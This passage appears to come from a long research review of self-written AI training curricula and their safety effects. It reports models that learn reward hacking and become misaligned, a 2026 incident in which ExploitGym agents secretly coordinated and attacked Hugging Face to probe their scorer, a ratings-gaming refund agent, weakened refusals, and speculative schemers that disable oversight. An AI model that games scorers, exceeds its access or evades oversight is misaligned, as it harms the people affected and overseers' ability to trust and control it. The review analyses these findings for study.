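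The measure of misalignment was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour, and two came from invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned as they did so, and ended with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Three comparisons help to explain the increase:

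- In a version of the environment with the loopholes closed, training didn't produce this increase.
- Some runs used the original environment but never learned to cheat, and their misalignment didn't rise.
- Other models trained with an instruction that said cheating was acceptable in this case. They cheated, but were about as well aligned as models that never learned to.

The runs that never learned to cheat had the same problems and the same faulty scorer as the runs that did, but training can reinforce cheating only if the model first tries it.

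The evidence for inoculation in reinforcement learning is mixed. In a separate replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Jose and Stastny found a benefit in their own environment, with five runs per condition.

They then tried to supply the framing before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents. These presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair faults. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

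Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. In another test, they used documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that then learned to cheat adopted those views. The documents a model was trained on can therefore change what it learns from a given set of problems. A developer can't safely judge that change by asking the model for its opinion.

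### Does it matter who wrote the answers?

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In the experiments described above, a reader could see what was odd about the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells a teacher model, for example, that it loves wolves. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples and ask it for its favourite animal.

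Nief and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. With the model's usual system prompt, the highest rate after fine-tuning was 50.4%, but the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time when the researchers left that prompt out at test time. Students fine-tuned with a prompt that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% under the usual one.

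The effect also depended on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 trains two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers between them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad 8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

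Here *W*₀ is the original matrix, *B* and *A* are the thin ones, *r* is the rank and α sets the strength of the addition. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues infer that, at some ranks, the easiest change that lets the student reproduce the teacher's numbers also gives it the teacher's preference. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, and none for a preference for dolphins.

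They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This conclusion is well supported for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the explanation also applies to those models.

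The teacher influences the student only through the numbers it writes. Nief and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in which the effect vanished when training skipped the tokens, or pieces of text, where teacher and student would make different predictions. Because the teacher in these experiments wrote the answers, not the prompts, the results don't show that a generator could pass on its traits just by choosing problems for a learner to solve.

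### How much comes from the problems?

The controls make it possible to compare how four things affect a model's later behavior: which problems it trains on, how those problems are framed, how its attempts earn credit, and who wrote the data.

| Influence | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problems | Medical data instead of insecure code, in Qwen3-32B | About 42% misaligned answers instead of 0% |
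| Framing | An instruction asking for malice during training, in GPT-4.1-mini | About 3% misaligned answers instead of 20% |
| Scoring | A coding environment without loopholes | No rise in misalignment |
| Author | Numbers from a teacher told to love wolves | Up to 50.4% of answers mention wolves, from 8.9% before training |

The figures in the top row come from Chua and colleagues (2025), whose results Schreiber and Goldstein report. The answers changed along with the problems, so the large effect may not come from the choice of problems alone. The format of the data matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment after its researchers turned advice-seeking examples into coding examples, or the reverse. Differences between subjects can be modest when the data are similar. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained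 on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

The influences also don't add up as shares of a total. Suppose a model becomes misaligned only if it learns to cheat and nothing in the prompt excuses the cheating. Closing the loopholes that let it cheat would prevent the misalignment, and so would adding an excuse to the prompt, so each influence would seem to account for 100% of the misalignment. The experiments on reward hacking look much like this.

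For supervised fine-tuning, the evidence suggests that the demonstrated answers and their framing shape what a model goes on to pursue more than the choice of problems does. The secure-code control makes this especially clear because its coding examples closely resemble the insecure ones apart from the flaws. In the maze terms, the control changes the success test but leaves the level much the same.

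Choosing problems could have more influence in reinforcement learning, because some problems reward cheating more than others. In Jose and Stastny's environment, an honest program fails a faulty test and scores 0, while a program that cheats scores 1, so an honest model's regret on that problem is 1. A generator that searches for high regret would keep choosing such problems until the model learned to cheat. Regret screens out impossible mazes, but not impossible coding problems that a weak scorer lets a model pass by cheating. Nobody in these studies tested such a generator, and Jose and Stastny didn't compare faulty problems with solvable ones under the same scorer.

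### Which motives does training favour?

These experiments mostly measure conduct, and the same conduct can come from different motives. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) proposed the *behavioral selection model* to predict which motives a training process is likely to produce. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, explains that the model considers *cognitive patterns*, the patterns of computation inside an AI that influence its actions. Training keeps some patterns and weakens others according to the actions they produce. To predict which ones will drive behaviour after training, one draws a diagram of what actions can cause and looks for patterns whose actions in training make those patterns most likely to be selected.

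Several kinds of pattern do well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. *Schemers* have a different long-term goal and behave well in training to gain the power to achieve it later. *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as making tests pass or flattering the user.

All three would cheat on Jose and Stastny's coding problems, but they would behave differently in use. A kludge might go on writing programs that only appear to work, a fitness-seeker might find new ways to influence its scores, and a schemer might try to disable human oversight. As with the cheese and the corner, researchers could in principle tell the motives apart by creating a situation where they lead to different actions. But a realistic test for a schemer would have to offer it a chance to gain power, and it might behave well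 if it recognised the test.

The follow-up's author acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own aims, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. The model also leaves out cultural change. Much of what people want comes from their culture rather than from natural selection among their ancestors, and AIs that share memories and messages could likewise develop new motives while in use. The author also acknowledges an assumption behind the claim that all three kinds of pattern act alike in training, which is that a single behaviour does best there.

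The inoculation experiments suggest a further difficulty for the behavioral selection model. With and without the instruction, Jose and Stastny's models cheated on the same problems and earned reward for it, yet only one group became broadly misaligned. A diagram of actions and rewards doesn't by itself predict this difference. The instruction may plausibly have let a different pattern, such as "do what the prompt allows", produce the cheating, but predicting this would require knowing which patterns the model already had and which the wording would bring out. The behavioral selection model can therefore narrow down the motives that fit a set of problems, as distinguishing levels do, but it can't identify which one a particular model will acquire.

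### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which an agent must use one particular weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

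Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were working on impossible exercises. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that material held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. METR concludes that learning this seemed to be the main motive for the attack, more than stealing answers.

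The agents spent much of their effort trying to deceive a scorer that they wrongly believed checked how they obtained the flag. Their stated goal was to obtain it through a particular weakness, but OpenAI's version of the exercises required only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had calculated.

METR's report doesn't establish that training on scored problems made these agents preoccupied with scorers. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the main model involved. The investigators couldn't run that model themselves, and they had no similar model with different training for comparison.

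The evaluation itself could also explain why agents studied the scorer. An agent with an impossible exercise, plenty of time and messages from others trying to cheat has reasons to do so, whatever its training problems were. METR says that impossible exercises push agents to search widely for ways to cheat. It also reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain if each one only wanted a high score for itself.

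The evidence about motives has its own weakness, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. METR says these agents were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, so training could have rewarded the habit. But behaviour can appear during training without earning extra reward. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR thinks a fuller inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a scorer it can fool and one with a scorer it can't, then give both the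 same impossible exercises.

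## What changes when one model both writes and solves the problems?

In PAIRED, separate networks build the mazes and attempt them, so training can push one towards high regret and the other towards low regret. Absolute Zero uses one language model to write and solve its problems, so training on either task also changes the network that does the other.

Zhao and colleagues designed the system because developers usually train reasoning models on problems that people have collected, and the supply of good ones may not keep up with demand. They also argue that a system that had surpassed human ability might learn little from problems written by people.

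### One round of Absolute Zero

The system keeps a store of earlier tasks. In each round, it shows the model a few of them and asks for a different one. Suppose the model responds with a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the input [3, 4, 8]. The system runs the program in Python and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, loads a package from a banned list or gives different outputs on two runs. This program passes and returns 12, which becomes the correct answer. The task goes into the store even if it later earns the model no reward.

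The same model then makes several attempts to predict the output. Each earns 1 if it matches Python's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The share of attempts that succeed, *s*, also determines what the model earns for having written the task:

$$r_{\text{write}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a *learnability reward*, which rewards a generator for problems that the learner sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If the model gives the correct answer, 12, in two of eight attempts, it receives a reward of 0.75 for writing the problem. The training algorithm then uses the rewards for both writing and solving to adjust the network.

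Zhao and colleagues say that the rule favours tasks of moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most when *s* is just above zero. The number of attempts explains the difference. If the model's true chance of success is *p* and it makes *n* attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the task then earns nothing. The average reward for writing it is

$$1 - p - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, when *p*, the model's chance of solving the task, is about 26%. A task that the model solves 5% of the time earns an average of only 0.29, because all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time. With more attempts, the reward would peak at harder tasks, so the number of attempts affects which problems the model learns to write as well as how much computing the training takes.

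### How much did it gain?

Zhao and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model specialized in programming. Training raised its average score on three coding and six maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model in 2025. That model had trained on 57,000 collected problems. The maths average of Zhao and colleagues' model rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on short programs. Some models trained on collected maths problems scored higher in maths, averaging up to 45.8. Overall gains were greater for larger models, at 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

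The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already trained on a great deal of text and code written by people, and had learned from it what a programming exercise looks like.

In a test on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding the model for writing good problems accounted for only a fifth of the gain. The full system raised the overall average from 39.8 to 46.8, and the average still reached 45.4 when the model wrote the problems but earned reward only for solving them. Removing the earlier tasks that the system shows the model as examples instead lowered the average more, to 43.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that writing and solving may interfere with each other because they share a network.

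### What does the shared network earn reward for?

Zhao and colleagues write the aim of training as a single quantity that the network should maximize. Leaving out the penalties for badly formatted responses, a task with success rate *s* contributes

$$r_{\text{write}} + \lambda s$$

where λ is the weight on solving. For any success rate strictly between 0 and 1, this equals (1 − *s*) + λ*s*, or 1 + (λ − 1)*s*. A task that the model always solves contributes λ, and one that it never solves contributes nothing.

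| Success rate | Reward for writing | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

When the rewards for writing and solving tasks have equal weight, every task that the model solves at least sometimes earns a total of exactly 1. The model therefore has a reason to avoid impossible tasks but not to prefer a challenging task to a trivial one. Doubling the weight on solving makes trivial tasks the most valuable, while halving it favours tasks that the model can solve but usually doesn't.

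Maximizing the total can also discourage the model from solving problems correctly. Suppose its success rate on one task rises from 50% to 80%. With equal weights, it gains 0.3 for solving and loses 0.3 because the task it wrote is now easier for it, so the total doesn't change. If the weight on solving is halved, the total falls from 0.75 to 0.6. A model that fully optimized this total would then score higher by deliberately getting some answers wrong.

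Absolute Zero avoids this because its training algorithm doesn't use the total. As Zhao and colleagues describe the calculation, each response earns only the reward for its own role, so a proposed task gets credit for learnability and an answer gets credit for being correct. The algorithm then compares each reward with others for the same role and type of task:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average reward in that group and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. A positive *A* makes the model more likely to produce similar responses, and a negative *A* makes it less likely to.

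Suppose the five tasks in the table form one group. The rewards for writing them average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The task with a 10% success rate gets an *A* of +1.70, and the task the model always solves gets −0.85. If the algorithm had used the equal-weight total instead, both would have got +0.5. Rewarding each role separately therefore teaches the model to stop writing trivial tasks, while the total would have encouraged it to write them.

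The weight λ also drops out. Doubling every reward for solving doubles both each reward's distance from the average and the standard deviation, so *A* stays the same. A developer who read only the stated objective might raise λ to make the model write easier problems, but this would have no effect.

The same model, tasks and success test can produce different incentives depending on how the algorithm assigns credit. If it credits problem-writing and problem-solving separately, training pushes the model towards writing tasks that it often fails and towards solving every task it attempts, so no single aim describes the whole model.

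### Later systems

Several systems from 2026 split the roles between models, keep a record of the learner's mistakes, or have the model write more of each problem. Most also replace Python's answer with something else.

| System | Which models take part | What earns the generator reward | What decides whether an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | One model in both roles | Tasks with a low but non-zero success rate | Running the program in Python |
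| DiagEvo | A generator and a learner that train in turn | Questions on which about half of the learner's answers agree | The learner's own most common answer |
| J-Zero | A generator, a learner and a judge | Low scores from the judge for the learner's answers | The judge, which also trains |
| G-Zero | A generator and a learner | Hints that make the learner's first answer less likely | A rule that prefers the answer given with the hint |
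| SPADE | One model in both roles | The difference between scores with and without a hint | Code that the model writes |

Choosing problems by difficulty has a weakness, because a question can get longer and harder while testing the same thing. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, which addresses this weakness. After each round, another language model compares a failed solution with one that reached the majority answer, finds the earliest step where the reasoning differs, and records the cause of the error, such as forgetting to check when an inequality holds with equality. The generator then writes some questions to target recorded causes and others freely. With the balance setting at 1, half the questions target recorded causes if failures from unresolved causes are as common as in the first round, and 20% do if those failures are a quarter as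 common.

On Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, DiagEvo raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 50.0 to 57.4. Absolute Zero reached 52.8, though Wei and colleagues took that figure from another paper. DiagEvo marks an error as mastered when the learner's answers to related questions agree with each other, so a learner that made the same mistake every time could pass.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks with no single correct answer, such as open-ended writing. A judge model scores the learner's responses from 0 to 1, and the generator gets a higher reward when those scores are low, minus a penalty for repetition. An impossible task could therefore get the highest reward. To limit the effect of such tasks, the system trains the learner only on tasks where its scores vary the most, which excludes those where every response scores badly.

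A fixed judge can teach the learner only the distinctions the judge already makes, so Chu and colleagues train the judge too, in a system called J-Zero. They train it on pairs of answers that they expect to differ in quality because of how the system produced them. For instance, they assume that the learner answers a task better than the generator that wrote it, since only the learner has practised answering. They report that J-Zero beat their baselines by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines got worse after two. J-Zero's test of success changes throughout training, within limits the researchers set by choosing which kinds of answer count as better.

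G-Zero has no judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have the generator write a question and a hint. The learner answers without the hint, and the system calculates how much less likely that answer becomes once the learner sees the hint:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

Here *q* is the question, *h* is the hint, π is the learner, and *a* is its answer, made up of *T* pieces of text. If the hint cuts the probability of every piece from 0.5 to 0.25, δ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The generator's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The learner then trains to prefer the answer it gives with the hint.

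A large δ shows that the hint changed the learner's answer, but a convincing false hint could also do that. Huang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee depends on hinted answers usually being better. They also train the learner only on the half of the pairs with the smaller values of δ, because very large changes can make training unstable. As in J-Zero, the learner often doesn't train on the problems that earn the generator the highest rewards, so the researchers' filter partly determines the curriculum.

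*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returns to using one model in both roles and has it write each environment as a complete Python program, including how the environment responds to actions and what earns reward. A simple example is a word game that gives feedback on each guess and a reward of 1 for finding the word within six tries. Unlike the model in Absolute Zero, this one also writes the scoring rule, so its test for success can be anything that a program of manageable length can compute.

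The model also writes a hint for each environment. It then attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the difference in score is its reward for writing the environment. If it scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without, it earns 0.6. It earns nothing for an impossible environment, where it scores 0 both times, or for a trivial one, where it scores 1 both times. Liu and colleagues point out that a generator rewarded for the learner's successes could raise scores without teaching anything. The same problem appears in the Absolute Zero calculation when solving has double weight.

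This estimate of regret is also flawed, because it can reward the generator for problems on which nobody could improve. Suppose an environment hides a random number from 1 to 100 and allows one guess, with no clues. A hint that reveals the number raises the average score from 0.01 to 1, so the generator's reward would be 0.99. True regret would be zero, since no policy without the hint can do better than chance. Unless other checks remove such environments, the quality of the curriculum depends on the model writing hints that help it reason, rather than hints that give it facts it couldn't have worked out.

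With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best fixed-environment system by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks. On two tests of software tool use, it improved scores by 5.7 and 13.9 points. No person wrote the individual success tests used in SPADE's training, so a developer would have to inspect the programs to know what the model had practised.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues noticed some worrying text when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with Absolute Zero. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning before answering that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight, even if nobody has to supply the problems.

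The passage is weak evidence of a new goal. Zhao and colleagues mention several such passages but don't say how often they occur, or whether they are more common than in a Llama model trained on other problems. The success test scores only the final answer, so training could reinforce any odd remark that happened to come before a correct prediction. The same could happen with textbook problems. The passage also doesn't show that the model did anything to outsmart anyone.

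### Falling safety scores

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety more systematically. They use *misevolution* to mean that a system's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended and harmful behaviour. They tested Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after training, using collections of harmful requests. Safety declined in every model. They also repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran one of the tests every ten steps. Safety trended gradually downward instead of failing suddenly.

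This can happen even when none of the problems the models write for themselves are harmful. Shao and colleagues tried to repair one model afterwards with a short period of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own problems.

A similar decline occurred in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer and generates its own tasks, making them harder as it improves. Before this training, the agent refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided links to phishing websites, which try to steal personal information. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked the links.

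The Absolute Zero models started from base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not gone through the training that teaches a chat assistant when to refuse. A base model may respond safely to a harmful request simply because it fails to produce a useful answer, so part of the decline could come from the models getting better at answering questions of any kind.

### Would problems written by people do the same?

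Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Shao and colleagues, reported that fine-tuning compromised the safety of language models even when users didn't intend it. To blame self-written problems in particular, one would need to compare them with similar problems from another source.

Shao and colleagues mainly compare each model with an earlier version of itself. This shows that safety fell during training, but it can't separate the effect of writing the problems from that of practising on them. Zhao and colleagues compared Absolute Zero with models trained on human-written problems, including some models that started from the same Qwen2.5-7B base, but only on coding and maths ability. Running the safety tests on those models would be a useful start. But the models differ in subject and training method, so a fairer test would train two copies of one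 model on the same number of Python tasks in the same format, one copy on tasks it wrote and the other on tasks people wrote.

Experiments with memory show that a system can become less safe without writing its own problems. Shao and colleagues asked a coding agent to repair real software faults from a standard benchmark and summarize useful strategies from its attempts. Adding these notes to the agent's prompt, without changing its network, lowered its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code from 99.4% to 54.4%. When the prompt also told the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently, the rate rose to 66.9%.

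In April 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the designers of Absolute Zero, studied this more closely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven language models harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing household chores in a simulator, and saved lessons from the attempts. They then tested the models on harmful tasks with and without the lessons. On three benchmarks, every model carried out more harmful tasks with the lessons. On a set of harmful web tasks, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%.

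A longer prompt might have distracted the models from their safety training. The researchers tested this in a second version of the experiment, where the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, by replacing the lessons with general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks with these instructions, 51% with the lessons and 37% with neither, so the content of the lessons mattered. Showing the agent more lessons at a time also made it less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

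Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias towards action. The lessons describe how to get things done, and a record of completed chores contains no examples of stopping. When the researchers also saved examples of refusals, the agents became safer but started to turn down harmless requests.

In the household simulator, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the lessons helped the model write its commands in the correct format. Before the lessons, formatting errors had kept it from completing the harmful task. This is direct evidence that a model can seem less cautious because it has become more competent, as may have happened with the Absolute Zero base models.

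These experiments make it doubtful that the harm comes from the model writing its own problems. Practice at completing tasks seems to be enough to cause it, whoever wrote the tasks. But the memory experiments leave the network unchanged, so they can't rule out that self-written problems do additional damage when training changes the network.

Having the model write its own problems probably also makes it harder to train the model to refuse. In Absolute Zero, a refusal can never match Python's output, so the success test never rewards one. The generator earns nothing for writing a task that the model ought to decline, because such a task would have a success rate of zero. A person who assembles the problems can include some where refusing is the right answer and score them accordingly. A developer who leaves the writing to the model would also have to change the success test, or repair the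 model afterwards as Shao and colleagues tried to do.

### Lost refusals and new motives

A model that stops refusing harmful requests has not necessarily acquired a goal of its own. If it writes malicious code when a user asks, it is following its stated goal more readily than before. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, fine-tuned models express hostile aims that nobody asked for. In a third case, an agent might click a phishing link because it no longer recognizes the danger.

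The safety tests on the Absolute Zero models measure how the models respond to harmful requests, so a model with no motive beyond doing what users say could still get a lower score. To find evidence of a new motive, researchers would need to give a model a harmless request and a chance to pursue something else.

One of Shao and colleagues' other experiments comes closer to this. They simulated a customer service agent that kept a record of its actions and customer ratings. For about 50 rounds, it behaved much as it had at the start. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded from its record that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60, it had become far less safe. In a related test, agents with similar records offered refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one.

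High ratings had become the agent's proxy goal, which fitted its past experience but went against the interests of the company it worked for. Customers supplied the problems, but the agent formed the goal from its own interpretation of the results. It kept that interpretation in a written record, so a developer could find the mistake and delete it. A similar goal in the network of an Absolute Zero model would leave no such record, and a test that only counts refusals would miss it.

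## Does writing its own curriculum make a system a self-directed agent?

The customer service agent acquired its own goal of getting high ratings, even though customers supplied its problems. An Absolute Zero model, by contrast, writes its own problems, but only when a program prompts it, and Zhao and colleagues chose the formula that determines which problems earn reward. Whether this makes the model self-directed depends partly on how we define the term, and researchers have proposed several definitions.

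### Four accounts of autonomy

Sigaud and colleagues classify agents by where their goals come from. An *extrinsic* agent gets its goals from an outside process, while an *autotelic* agent generates them entirely within itself. A *teachable* agent also generates goals internally, but other agents can influence that process with demonstrations, descriptions, instructions or feedback. A child who invents games but takes suggestions from a parent would be teachable. An agent remains extrinsic even if the outside process matches goals perfectly to its progress, so improving that process doesn't make the learner more autonomous.

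These definitions apply to open-ended agents, which keep adopting new goals indefinitely. An agent can choose its own goals without being open-ended, because it might pick from the same short list forever. Whether a goal counts as new depends on the observer. One person might regard a maze with an extra wall as a new problem, while another might see every maze as the same problem.

Colas and colleagues describe autotelic agents as generating both their own goals and their own learning signals, but they also count an agent that only selects its goals, even if engineers have decided how it represents them, which ones are valid and what counts as achieving them. More advanced agents learn some or all of these things. In one family of methods, an agent practises a set of skills while a second network is trained to infer which skill it is using from the situations it reaches. The agent earns reward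 when its behaviour makes the skill easy to identify, so the test of success develops during training.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, distinguish between objects, agents and autonomous agents. For them, an agent is an object that serves a goal, which need not be its own. A coffee cup is an agent only while it serves someone's purpose, such as storing coffee. An autonomous agent generates goals from its own *motivations*, which are desires or preferences that don't derive from further goals. Greed, for example, doesn't describe any state of the world, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. They introduce motivations to avoid an infinite regress in which every agent takes its goals from another agent and no goal has a source.

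Their example is a factory robot with three motivations: fitting tyres to cars, keeping its power up and avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, it can replace the goal of fitting a tyre with the goal of recharging. It counts as autonomous because it generates goals in response to its circumstances, although somebody presumably built in its motivations.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give a stricter account in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They accept that every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer, who can be a programmer or, metaphorically, nature. But they hold that an agent also develops new goals while pursuing the original ones, and that these depend on its individual history. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking every object it finds.

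A self-driving laboratory can form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and use the results to form new hypotheses without human feedback. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't consider this enough for agency, because people still prescribe what the laboratory does and how. The laboratory closely resembles a system that writes its own curriculum, since both use past results to decide what to try next.

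### Training on self-imposed goals

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) describes ULEE, a system that first trains entirely on goals it sets itself, with no reward from the environment. It learns in 13-by-13 grids divided into rooms, where rules determine what happens when objects meet or the agent interacts with them.

In ULEE's main version, a goal specifies how many objects of each kind should be on the grid. For example, if a rule turns a ball and a square into a key when they touch, one goal might be a grid with one fewer ball, one fewer square and one more key.

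A goal-search policy explores each grid first, and the system turns some of the situations it reaches into candidate goals. A separate network predicts how difficult each candidate would be for the main policy. The system picks a random candidate of intermediate difficulty, and the main policy attempts it several times in a row. The goal-search policy earns reward for reaching situations that the network predicts will be difficult. It can propose only situations it has reached, so it can't fill the curriculum with impossible goals, a problem PAIRED solved by using regret.

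The system estimates the difficulty of a goal *g* from the last *K* attempts:

$$d(g) = 1 - \frac{\text{successful attempts among the last } K}{K}$$

Candidates with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9 qualify. Difficulty is the main policy's failure rate over its last ten attempts, so three successes in those ten give a difficulty of 0.7. If the policy fails 20 times and then succeeds in all of the last ten, the difficulty is zero, because the early attempts are for exploration and don't count. A measure based on first attempts would have rated the same goal as impossible. Pappalardo found that accounting for the policy's adaptation across attempts helped more as the test tasks became harder.

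After this training, only the main policy is tested. It receives no description of its goal, but it remembers earlier observations, actions and rewards, so it can work out what earns reward and repeat it. Within 20 attempts, it reached more than twice as many goals on unseen tasks as either random behaviour or a policy trained with DIAYN, a method that rewards distinguishable skills. However, on two of the three sets of tasks, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks even after it had time to adapt.

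### Applying the accounts

The table compares the four accounts on PAIRED, Absolute Zero and ULEE. Its columns follow the order in which the accounts appeared above, and its entries require some interpretation.

| System | Source of goals | Own goals and learning signals? | Goals from its own motivations? | New goals beyond those given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED's learner | Outside (extrinsic) | No | No | Not by design |
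| PAIRED as one unit | Inside (autotelic) | Yes, using the researchers' rule for success | Yes, if regret counts as a motivation | No, only new mazes |
| Absolute Zero model in training | Inside, if the system includes the training program | Partly, since Python scores the answers | Yes, if learnability counts as the model's motivation | Not shown |
| The same model answering questions | Outside (extrinsic) | No | No | Not shown |
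| ULEE during training on its own goals | Inside (autotelic) | Yes, using the designer's type of goal | Yes, if seeking difficulty counts as a motivation | Not shown |
| ULEE's main policy afterwards | Outside (extrinsic) | No | No | Not shown |

Under the first three accounts, a system can stop being autonomous without any change to its network. The Absolute Zero model has the same weights at the end of training as when it answers its first question from a user, but nobody asks it to write problems anymore, and no formula rewards it for writing them. This loss of autonomy is hard to reconcile with Luck and d'Inverno's account, in which autonomous agents are permanent, unlike the coffee cup. It suggests that the motivation belonged to the training program rather than the model.

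The fourth account has a different difficulty. A mouse that learns to seek the corner when its developers rewarded only cheese has acquired a goal from its own training history that nobody gave it. It therefore seems to meet part of the requirement, but few people would call it self-directed. The monkey develops new uses for a stone while looking for food, but the mouse didn't start seeking the corner as a way to get cheese. Training left it with one goal instead of another. A new goal is therefore weak evidence of self-direction unless it grows out of what the system is already trying to do.

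A system can also meet the fourth account without writing a curriculum. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss an experiment in which ChatGPT controls the inhabitants of a simulated town. Each inhabitant starts with a paragraph about its identity and makes plans that depend on its remembered experiences, but it doesn't train on problems it wrote for itself. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could regard these characters as genuine agents within the simulation, although the researchers who built the town don't claim this.

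### Where does the system end?

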